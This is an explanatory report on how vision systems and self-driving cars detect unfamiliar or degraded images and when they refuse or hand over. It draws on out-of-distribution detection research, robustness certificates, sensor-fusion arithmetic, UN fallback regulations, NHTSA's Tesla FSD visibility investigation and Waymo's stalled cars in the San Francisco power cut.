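Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with single numbers instead of images. Familiar and unfamiliar values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density of unfamiliar values divided by that of familiar values is then exp(2x − 2). The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar values, so a detector that uses only p(x), the density of familiar values, gives them the same score. But 2 is about seven times as common among unfamiliar values as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 1/400 as common.

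The image monitor in the runway study has this limitation, because its limits depend only on which values were rare in training.

#### Coping with a change or detecting it

Li and colleagues also see a conflict between keeping a network's answers correct when an image's appearance changes and detecting that change from the network's outputs, two goals that developers often pursue together. For mild changes, developers usually want the answer to stay correct, so they design and train the network to respond the same way before and after the change. The better this works for brightness, the harder it is to detect a brightness change from the network's outputs. A separate check on the image or the camera settings avoids this conflict, although it may still reject images that the network can handle.

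### Judging a flawed signal by the errors it catches

A monitor can reduce risk without establishing where an image came from. Guérin and colleagues had already argued in 2022 that a monitor's purpose is to reject wrong answers. By that standard, some of the failures that Li and colleagues describe matter less. For example, low confidence on a picture with several objects is a false alarm if the aim is to find new classes, but it may be a useful warning if the network makes more mistakes on such pictures.

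The dog pictures are a problem by either standard because the feature distance hardly separates them from familiar pictures. Counting the errors a monitor catches will reveal this weakness only if the test includes dogs or something similar.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested how much a flawed signal can add to confidence. Their system accepts an answer only if both its confidence and a second score are above their thresholds, and every accepted wrong answer counts as an error, whether the image is familiar or not. They averaged the error rate among accepted answers over all levels of coverage, measured as the share of familiar images accepted. With nearest-neighbour distance as the second score, the results were:

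| Network and familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Confidence alone | Confidence and distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Similar to familiar ones | 0.202 | 0.197 | 3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Very different | 0.368 | 0.335 | 9% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Similar to familiar ones | 0.241 | 0.229 | 5% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Very different | 0.098 | 0.079 | 19% |

The distance helps much more with images that look very different from the training set than with similar ones, which is consistent with the failure on dogs.

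These figures are optimistic because the method uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. In a more realistic experiment, *From Misclassifications to Outliers* chose the thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images and tested them on a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and handwritten digits. It used a different second score, ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values, and measured performance as an F1 score out of 100 for accepting right answers.

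Adding the second score raised F1 from 24.4 to 26.0 with thresholds chosen beforehand, and would have raised it from 27.2 to 31.9 with the best possible thresholds for the test images. The second score therefore helped on a shift that the developers had not prepared for, but the gain was only about a third of what ideal thresholds would have given.

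## Can better training or better sensors remove the need to refuse?

Better training and better sensors let a vision system answer correctly in conditions where it previously had to refuse, but it will still have to refuse in others. Training can only help a network use the information in an image, and a dark enough image contains too little. A second sensor can supply some of the missing information, but it also has limits.

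### Should a system refuse a dark cat at all?

Many researchers think a detector should never reject a picture just because it is dark. A dark photograph of a cat has a correct answer among the network's classes, so refusing it treats a fixable weakness as a permanent limit. The paper *ClusterMine* (2025) describes the ideal detector as sensitive to new classes and robust to covariate shift.

Full-spectrum OOD detection tests whether a system can accept unusual-looking images of known classes and reject only images of new classes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the energy score's AUROC was 0.840 in the standard test and 0.667 in the full-spectrum test. An AUROC of 0.667 means that when an image of a known class is paired with an image of a new class, the score ranks the new-class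 image as more familiar about a third of the time.

Their own method replaces a picture's features, in order of size, with average values from familiar pictures. Its AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.703. ASH, the best of the 22 methods in the full-spectrum comparison, reached 0.763. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of known-class pictures, it also accepted 57 per cent of new-class ones. Current detectors evidently respond to changes in appearance as well as to new classes.

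Other researchers want detectors to flag corrupted images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, counts corrupted ImageNet pictures among the inputs to detect. Flagging a badly degraded picture of a cat is therefore correct in that test but an error in a full-spectrum test, where the detector should accept it.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend this approach for medical images in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, then tested them on photographs containing ink marks or colour charts. These additions did not change the correct diagnoses, but accuracy fell substantially. They argue that when a covariate shift hides or removes the evidence a diagnosis needs, a correct answer is a matter of luck and the system should still reject it.

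The dispute is partly about terminology, since both sides could agree that the system should answer when it recognises a cat in a dim picture and refuse when the picture is black. The harder cases are images that a better network could classify but the present one cannot. The system should refuse these until its developers improve the network.

### Training on a wider range of light

The easiest improvement is brightness augmentation. During training, a program multiplies each picture's pixel values by a random factor, perhaps between 0.2 and 1.5, and keeps the label. The network learns to give the same answer at every brightness in that range, and nobody has to take or label new photographs. However, multiplication does not reproduce the noise and blur of real night pictures.

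A program can also learn the brightness change from photographs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training a model to make dark pictures of traffic signs resemble bright ones, then using that model to train classifiers. On bright test pictures, these classifiers did 10 to 20 per cent better than ordinary ones. The method needs examples of the new conditions, so it cannot prepare a network for a change that nobody has photographed. The experiment also tested a change from dark to bright, which is the reverse of what happens at nightfall.

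Training on real night pictures also exposes the network to noise, blur and artificial light. In the trail-camera test by Hashemi and colleagues, this greatly improved results after dark, but the network still did much worse on night pictures than on a test set of mostly day pictures.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, compared the two kinds of training in a driving simulator. For each of two roads, they trained one small steering network in clear conditions and another in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The car travelled at 20 miles an hour and could drift 0.67 metres from the middle of its lane before crossing the edge. The largest drifts, in metres, were:

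| Road | Condition | Trained on clear only | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Highway | Fog | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Highway | Night | Left lane | 0.26 |
| Highway | Low sun | Left lane | 0.16 |
| City road | Clear | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| City road | Fog | Left lane | 0.59 |
| City road | Night | Left lane | 0.30 |
| City road | Low sun | Left lane | 0.67 |

Mixed training brought every condition within the limit, although low sun on the city road left no margin. The networks with mixed training were also larger, which may explain part of the gain. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more networks on mixed conditions, but none passed a stricter driving test. Every network that reached the fog test failed it.

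### Adapting during use

Developers cannot collect images of every condition beforehand, so some systems use test-time adaptation, which adjusts the network to the unlabelled images it receives in use. A network with batch normalisation can, for example, replace the averages it recorded from daylight images with averages from recent night images. Other methods change the weights to make the network more confident on recent images. This is riskier because, without labels, the network may become more confident in its mistakes.

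Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, leave the network unchanged and adapt only the detector. Their method, DART, keeps two running averages of the network's features, one for images that seem to show known classes and one for images that seem to show new classes. It uses confidence to sort the first batch. After that, it scores each image by its distance from the two averages:

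score = distance from new / (distance from known + distance from new)

An image at a distance of 2 from the known average and 6 from the new one scores 0.75, so it probably belongs to a known class. After each batch, DART moves both averages a little towards the images it has just sorted, so they can follow the features as fog thickens or light fades.

Lee and colleagues tested DART on ImageNet pictures and pictures of new classes, all with ImageNet-C's fifteen kinds of damage at full strength. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the known-class pictures, DART accepted 19.2 per cent of the new-class ones, and the next best method accepted 59.3 per cent. A nearest-neighbour detector, which relies on a fixed record of training features, accepted 95.6 per cent, making it almost useless here.

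In the main tests, half the images in every batch showed new classes, which would be unusual on a road. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when only 1 per cent of images show new classes, provided its averages have settled early. DART did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.68, when the new classes came from five different collections at once. It also does not correct the class name. If the network calls a damaged picture of a cat "dog", the test still counts accepting that picture as a success.

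### What a brightness certificate proves

A test covers only the brightness levels that somebody tried. A formal certificate covers every level within a stated range. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, define one for an Airbus prototype. For an image x that the network f classifies correctly, the certificate proves that:

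f(x + b) = f(x) for every b from −β to β

Here b is a number added to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A verification program treats b as an extra input to the network and checks whether any permitted value changes the answer. Elboher and colleagues tried values of β up to 0.5 and found the network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness, which is a bad sign for night use. Each certificate of this kind also applies to only one image.

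The range of brightness changes that a detector is proven to handle can be tiny. *VerifIoU* (2024) examined a runway detector under a brightness change of 0.002, about half a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even then, the detector was unstable when the aircraft was far from the runway.

#### From clear daylight to night

Ghalan and colleagues cover a much larger change by blending two simulated pictures taken from the same position:

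x(s) = clear picture + s × (night picture − clear picture), with s from 0 to 1

The same formula covers fog and low sun. The program divides the range of s into sixteen parts and calculates how far the steering could move in each. It repeats this at positions along the road and averages the results, because a brief error that soon reverses has little effect on the car's path.

The permitted steering error comes from the car's motion. At speed v, a small constant error δ (in radians) in a car with wheelbase L produces a sideways drift of about v²δT² / 2L after T seconds. Setting the drift to the margin m gives:

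δ = 2Lm / (v²T²)

With L = 3.005 metres, m = 0.668 metres, v = 8.94 metres per second and T = 1.85 seconds, the limit is 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84 degrees.

On the highway, the certificates agreed with the simulated driving in every condition. The network with mixed training received certificates for fog, night and low sun. On the city road, the same network drove successfully in fog and at night but received no certificate for either. The proof allows the strength of the fog or darkness to differ at each position, and the worst combinations exceeded the limit by about 20 per cent.

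In the calculation, an intermediate condition could also be worse than an extreme one. For the city-road network trained only on clear conditions, low sun at full strength shifted the steering by 0.37 times the limit, but a 60 per cent blend shifted it by 1.87 times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the car left its lane, but their explanation is incomplete because the car was driving in full-strength low sun when it failed. They set the steering limit using the highway, and it may be too loose for the city road.

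These certificates cover blended images, and a blend halfway between day and night differs from a real photograph of dusk. They also measure how much the steering changes from the network's own steering in clear conditions, so they do not show that the original steering was correct.

#### Certificates that include refusal

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, use a statistical certificate. They find the 500 most similar pictures in the training set, measure how those pictures vary and add random variations of the same kind to the new picture. The network classifies 100 varied copies, and the most common answer wins. If p is a cautious lower estimate of that answer's share of the votes, the certified radius is:

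r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ sets the size of the variations, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If all 100 votes agree, p is about 0.93 at the 99.9 per cent confidence level that Niazi and colleagues use, and r is 1.5σ. If only 60 agree, p is below 0.5 and the classifier abstains, so the guarantee depends on the classifier being allowed to refuse.

In a test on 100 photographs of faces, the network had to recognise smiles. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 92 per cent for the new method and 45 per cent for the older one, which adds equal noise in every direction. The two methods certify different sets of changes, so the gap does not mean that one network is twice as robust as the other. The new certificate also covers only variations found among similar pictures. If those pictures were all taken in daylight, it offers little assurance about pictures taken at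 night.

### Giving the system more to work with

Brightening a picture after taking it adds no light, and Park and colleagues found that it helped vision-language models only in deep darkness. A better camera can collect more light. Doubling the diameter of the lens opening lets in four times as much, or two stops more, without the motion blur of a longer exposure.

Automatic exposure control can lag behind a sudden change in light. *Lost in Fog* (2026), a study of AI driving models, multiplies brightness by 0.4 to imitate a tunnel entrance and by 1.6 to imitate direct sun glare.

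High dynamic range (HDR) imaging combines short and long exposures so that one picture can show both headlights and the dark road beside them. A pixel that fills up at 10,000 photons and has read noise equivalent to 5 photons can record a brightness ratio of about 2,000 to 1, or 11 stops. Adding an exposure one-sixteenth as long extends this by four stops at the bright end. The short exposure does not improve the darkest areas, and anything that moves between exposures may appear twice.

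Other sensors avoid the need for visible light:

| Sensor | What it detects | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera | Heat given off by objects | Shows warm people and animals in complete darkness | Little contrast when the surroundings are equally warm |
| Radar | Echoes of radio waves | Measures distance and speed through darkness and fog | Poor detail |
| LiDAR | Echoes of laser pulses | Measures shape and distance in darkness | Loses range in fog |

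None of them can read the colour of a traffic light.

Fog weakens a LiDAR pulse on the way out and on the way back. If fog weakens the laser about as much as it weakens visible light, then in fog with a meteorological optical range of 100 metres, only 5 per cent of a pulse remains after it travels to an object 50 metres away and back. Patel and Jung's LiDAR system also made more errors in rain.

### When sensors disagree

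The case for using cameras alone is that people designed road signs, signals and markings for eyes, and people drive mainly by sight. Cameras are also cheap and record fine detail. Adding a sensor creates the problem of deciding what to do when radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows an empty road. This is a common argument for decisions such as Tesla's removal of radar from its cars.

The difficulty is real, because every rule for combining sensors trades missed objects against false alarms. Suppose that at night a camera misses 20 per cent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of empty scenes. A second sensor misses 10 per cent and raises false alarms on 3 per cent. If their errors are independent, the results are:

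| Rule for braking | Pedestrians missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20% | 1% |
| Second sensor alone | 10% | 3% |
| Either sensor detects something | 2% | 4% |
| Both sensors detect something | 28% | 0.03% |

A system that brakes when either sensor detects something misses a tenth as many pedestrians as the camera alone, but it has four times as many false alarms, and needless hard braking in traffic is dangerous. A system that brakes only when both sensors detect something misses more pedestrians than the camera alone.

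The benefit shrinks if the sensors fail together. If heavy rain makes both miss the same 5 per cent of pedestrians and their other errors are independent, the "either" rule misses 5.8 per cent instead of 2. So a camera and a radar usually make a better pair than two identical cameras, which darkness would affect in the same way.

When sensors disagree, a system has options between ignoring the disagreement and braking hard. It can slow down while it collects more images, or rely less on the camera when the exposure settings indicate low light. A camera-only system also has to decide when its images are unreliable, but it has less evidence for that decision and no other sensor to fall back on. Combining a camera with other sensors is therefore the stronger design for systems that must operate in darkness and fog, provided that developers test the combined system as well as each sensor.

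### What training cannot recover

Suppose two scenes, one with a pedestrian and one without, produce identical black pictures. A network that uses only the picture must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them no matter how well its developers train it.

Usually some information survives. Suppose a pedestrian's coat sends an average of 10 photons to each pixel, the road behind sends 8, and the read noise is equivalent to 5 photons. The difference is 2 photons, but the scatter at one pixel is √(10 + 25), or about 5.9. Averaging over n pixels divides the scatter by √n. If the detector knows both average levels and a pedestrian is present half the time, its lowest possible error rate is roughly:

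| Pixels covering the pedestrian | Scatter of the average | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 43% |
| 9 | 2.0 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 5% |
| 400 | 0.3 | 0.04% |

Good training can bring a network closer to these rates, which is why a network may find a nearby pedestrian in a picture that looks black to a person, but training cannot beat them with the same picture. For a distant pedestrian who covers nine pixels, refusing to answer on every such picture is better than always answering if a refusal does less than 31 per cent as much harm as an error. A wider lens or several frames would supply more photons and move the limit to darker scenes or more distant pedestrians.

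Solving the brightness problem would still leave other kinds of shift. Wu and colleagues list sixteen kinds of visual difficulty, of which only four involve lighting. The others include transparent objects and clutter. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested a network that judges whether a runway is visible and that had no special training for robustness. Its answer could be guaranteed for only 16 per cent of the test images when the camera could move by 10 centimetres, and for 1 per cent when it could rotate by one degree. A classifier of cats and dogs also has no correct answer for a frog, however well it handles dark images.

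## What happens when a self-driving car reaches its limits?

A self-driving car that reaches its limits has to hand control to a person or bring itself to a stop, and it has to keep driving safely while it does so. An image classifier can withhold its answer and wait, but a moving car always needs a steering angle and a speed. At 108 kilometres an hour, it travels 30 metres in each second of delay. Acting on a bad answer can be just as dangerous. DeepXplore, for example, led a driving network to steer towards a guardrail. Handing over or stopping takes time and space, so a car that refuses too late may not have enough of either to do so safely.

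### Handing over and stopping

In SAE's J3016 standard, "fallback" is the response when the automation fails or the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD). A person may take over driving, or either the person or the system may bring the car to a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

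The standard's levels of automation differ in who has to provide the fallback:

| Level | Who watches the road | What happens at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver takes over at once, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system | The system requests a takeover, and a person must be ready to respond |
| 4 | The system | The system brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself |
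| 5 | The system | As at level 4, but the design has no limits on road type or weather |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a level 2 system despite its name. *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which covers driver-assistance systems of this kind, requires the driver to supervise throughout. Waymo's driverless taxis are at level 4.

Handing over to a driver is the simplest fallback for the designers, because a person can often see and understand a scene on which the network fails. But a level 3 driver may have been reading for half an hour and needs time to look up, work out what is happening and take the wheel. A level 2 driver is supposed to be watching already, but may have stopped paying attention after months of uneventful trips.

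A driverless car avoids the problem of inattention, but its sensors may be unreliable just when it needs them to find a safe place to stop. To pull onto the hard shoulder in fog, for example, it must detect the shoulder and anything already parked there. The car can use a stored map, other sensors and data from the last few seconds, but it still has to travel some distance with poor information.

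Stopping can also leave a car in a dangerous place. Under proposed UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. Examples of where it might stop include the lane it was driving in, the hard shoulder, a place off the motorway and the nearest parking space. A car that stops in its lane in thick fog is no longer at risk of driving into something, but a lorry could hit it from behind.

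*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two deadly US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its public crash reports, so it is unclear whether either car had stopped because it reached a limit. The crashes still suggest that stopping is not always safe.

### What international rules require

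UN Regulation 157 is the main international rule on handing control from level 3 systems back to the driver. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 kilometres an hour. When the system detects that it must give up control, it issues a transition demand, a warning for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

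At 30 metres a second, the car travels 300 metres during those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres. If the driver doesn't respond, the car therefore needs 17.5 seconds and more than 400 metres to stop after the system detects the limit, and the system has to drive competently the whole way.

For this reason, the operating limit must come well before the point at which the network stops working. The car can predict nightfall or the end of a motorway and ask the driver to take over early, but a bank of fog behind a bend may leave no time for an orderly handover. Regulation 157 allows the car to start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, and requires harder emergency braking if a collision is imminent. It also requires manufacturers to have a strategy for conditions that shorten the range of the sensors. In those conditions, the system might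 reduce speed, hand back control or refuse to switch on.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved a broader regulation for automated driving systems in general, but it was not yet in force in December. The regulation, which will be UN Regulation 185, requires these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News (2026). UN News expected it to take effect within about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of them object.

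The new rule uses the term "mitigated risk condition", and there was debate during drafting about how safe the stopping place must be. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed requiring any automated driving system that leaves its ODD to aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules, whether or not a person is available to take over. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the reporting requirements, points out that manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach the required stopped condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place. Regulators might therefore have no record of the stops they most need to study.

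China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a level 3 car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if its user fails to take over, and must be able to change lanes to do so. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### How early a warning has to come

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts, the distance it covers before the brakes act and the distance it covers while braking. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking rate a:

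stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Take a car at 30 metres a second, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s²:

30 × 1.5 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 45 + 75 = 120 metres

Now suppose glare prevents the cameras from detecting a stationary car more than 60 metres away. If the driver reacts when the obstacle comes into range, the moving car travels 45 metres before the brakes act. Braking over the remaining 15 metres slows it only to 26.8 metres a second, so it hits the obstacle with about 80 per cent of its original kinetic energy.

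To find the highest speed at which the car could stop within a distance D, we set the stopping distance equal to D and solve for v:

v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

With D = 60 metres, this gives √(81 + 720) − 9 = 19.3 metres a second, or about 70 kilometres an hour. The safe speed falls quickly as the reliable range shrinks:

| Reliable range of sight | Highest speed at which the car can stop in time |
|---|---|
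| 120 metres | 30.0 metres a second |
| 100 metres | 26.8 metres a second |
| 60 metres | 19.3 metres a second |
| 30 metres | 12.0 metres a second |
| 15 metres | 7.2 metres a second |

The same arithmetic gives the least useful warning time. A car doing 30 metres a second covers 120 metres in 4 seconds, so the driver needs at least that much notice to avoid a stationary obstacle by braking:

| Warning before the car would reach the obstacle | Speed at impact |
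|---|---|
| 1 second | 30.0 metres a second |
| 2 seconds | 26.8 metres a second |
| 3 seconds | 19.0 metres a second |
| 4 seconds | The car stops just in time |

A warning one second before a crash comes too late for the driver's foot to reach the brake. Swerving might help, but only if the next lane is free and the driver can see that it is.

These figures are for a dry road and an alert driver. If the driver takes 5 seconds to react, the stopping distance rises from 120 to 225 metres. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², an alert driver needs 195 metres. If the obstacle is a car moving ahead at a steady 20 metres a second, the driver only has to slow down by 10 metres a second, and a gap of about 23 metres is enough.

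A car can slow down instead of stopping or carrying on at full speed. This is a partial refusal, and it makes the remaining range of sight sufficient again. But slowing gently from 30 to 19.3 metres a second, at 2 m/s², takes more than 5 seconds and about 130 metres, so the car should begin before it enters the glare. It can often do so, because the sun's position is predictable. The car has less warning of airborne dust. Slowing is also risky on a fast road, where the drivers behind may be dazzled by the same sun.

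### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers too late or not at all. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had FSD engaged when it entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian.

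By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. It then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The analysis covers the roughly 3.2 million Teslas equipped with FSD, whether or not they have a known fault.

#### A monitor that used the same cameras

In mid-2021, Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation, Tesla developed a degradation detection system as it made this change. The system is a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver, who is the fallback.

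In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where the monitor missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The network missed the vehicle, and the monitor, which relied on the same cameras, did not warn in time that the network's view was poor. A radar would have supplied separate evidence that something was ahead, but NHTSA's published documents do not establish that it would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

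Tesla began work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla does not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or suggest that it would have made a difference in the other six. NHTSA wrote in its summary opening the second stage that its concern covers both the original monitor and the updated version.

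Tesla has also said that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" removes the effect of glare on its cameras. If this means that the network uses raw sensor readings instead of a processed image, it could keep detail that ordinary image processing discards. It could not recover detail from a pixel already saturated with light, and it would not let the cameras see through dust or fog. NHTSA has asked which cars have the technique and what Tesla's tests of it found.

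#### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks the company to describe the limits of its system. For each version since 2020, Tesla must say which kinds of reduced visibility:

- may weaken FSD's ability to detect the path ahead
- FSD recognises and continues to drive in
- FSD recognises and responds to by handing control to the driver
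- FSD cannot recognise

The last item is the most important for safety, since the driver gets no warning in those conditions. It is also the hardest to answer completely, because Tesla can list only the conditions it has discovered through tests and crashes.

The letter also asks for the time between steps, from when an obscured area comes into view to when FSD detects it, warns the driver and disengages. These delays add to the driver's reaction time. Suppose the monitor takes 1 second to detect glare and another half second to sound an alert, and the driver then takes 1.5 seconds to react. The total delay is 3 seconds. This raises the stopping distance from 30 metres a second from 120 to 165 metres, and lowers the highest safe speed with 60 metres of visibility from 19.3 to 14.3 metres a second.

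NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. A footnote says that headlights may clear darkness, wipers may clear rain, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The nine crashes are therefore evidence about glare and airborne particles, with little bearing on how a camera-only car copes with an unlit road. The footnote explains what the investigation covers and is not a finding that Tesla's cameras work well at night.

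NHTSA also asks about the balance between missed dangers and false alarms, including how often the monitor triggers correctly and incorrectly, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced needless braking in poor visibility. Another question is why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert might annoy drivers less and keep them from ignoring it, but a driver looking out of the side window may never notice it.

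In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limitations of using cameras alone. The document is not public, and its title is not reliable evidence of its contents.

#### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's general defence is that the driver is responsible. According to a news report on a separate investigation of FSD, reposted by the Canadian group FIPA, Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene. A footnote on Tesla's website says much the same. On this view, a late warning is not the cause of a crash, because the driver of a level 2 car should be watching the road and can see the glare too.

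The argument is right about how a level 2 system is meant to work, but it depends on drivers understanding the limits. A driver can see that the sun is low without knowing that the system can no longer detect the car ahead. NHTSA also quotes public statements that could mislead drivers about those limits, including a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a claim that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they had to intervene.

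Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". The question about which conditions FSD can recognise was still due in August. In early December 2026, the investigation was still open and had not led to a recall. NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, according to *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an article in Electrek, a trade publication that is very critical of Tesla. The analysis can end with a recall or with NHTSA closing the case.

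The nine crashes don't establish how often FSD fails in glare, because nobody has published how many miles it drove in such conditions or how often its monitor warned drivers in time. Comparing FSD with human drivers, who also crash in low sun, would require the same information. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that problems with its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. The documents are still good evidence that a car with a monitor, a warning and a human fallback can crash because the warning comes too late for the driver to act.

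### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Self-driving cars can also cause problems by stopping too readily, as Waymo's driverless taxis did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights across the city went dark. Some Waymo cars switched on their hazard lights and stopped before the junction. Others stopped in the middle of it, and drivers had to swerve around them. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars that froze with passengers on board.

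Waymo had foreseen that its cars would meet dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars requested them at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

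Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds for a check, so that together they can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests a minute cause little delay. If a power cut raises the number to 26 a minute, the queue grows by 6 every minute. After ten minutes, 60 cars are waiting, each of which may be blocking a junction, and a new request takes 3 minutes to reach the front.

The power cut made many cars refuse at once, so staffing based on the average number of requests was bound to fall short. Chow's rule compares the chance of an error with the harm of a refusal and treats that harm as fixed. During the power cut, the harm of each refusal rose with every additional car that stopped. A threshold that is sensible for one taxi on a quiet street can therefore be wrong for several hundred taxis in a city where the traffic lights are out.

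Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's procedures treat each car as a separate problem.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo paused its service as city officials urged residents to stay off the roads. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The company said it would improve its emergency procedures, work with the city to prepare for such events and update its training for police and fire crews.

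The main technical change gives the cars information about power cuts in the area, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This could reduce refusals without simply accepting more risk. When a car detects no lit lamp at a junction, the signal may have lost power, or the network may have missed a red light. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark and the network misses a lit one 1 time in 1,000. The probability that the signal is really dark is then:

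0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 9 per cent

Asking for confirmation is clearly right, because the light is probably working. If the car knows that half the signals in the district have lost power, the same calculation gives:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 99.9 per cent

The picture and the network are the same, but the car now has good reason to treat the junction as a four-way stop. It still has to decide when to go, which may be difficult among confused drivers, pedestrians and police officers directing traffic by hand.

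In its statement, Waymo did not say how many checks the cars requested, how long they waited or how many stopped in a junction, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the congestion the cars caused. Waymo mainly blames the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. The incident does not show that the cars should have crossed without checking, since a wrong decision at a busy junction can kill someone. A better fallback might have been to pull over to the kerb before reaching a dark junction, which would have been just as cautious and left the cars much less in the way.

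Where a driverless car stops matters most to emergency services, because a stationary taxi may delay an ambulance even when it poses little risk to its passengers. The car's own sensors and confidence scores do not measure that harm. In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop their vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department as saying that a vehicle that cannot interact safely with first responders is "a danger to the general public".
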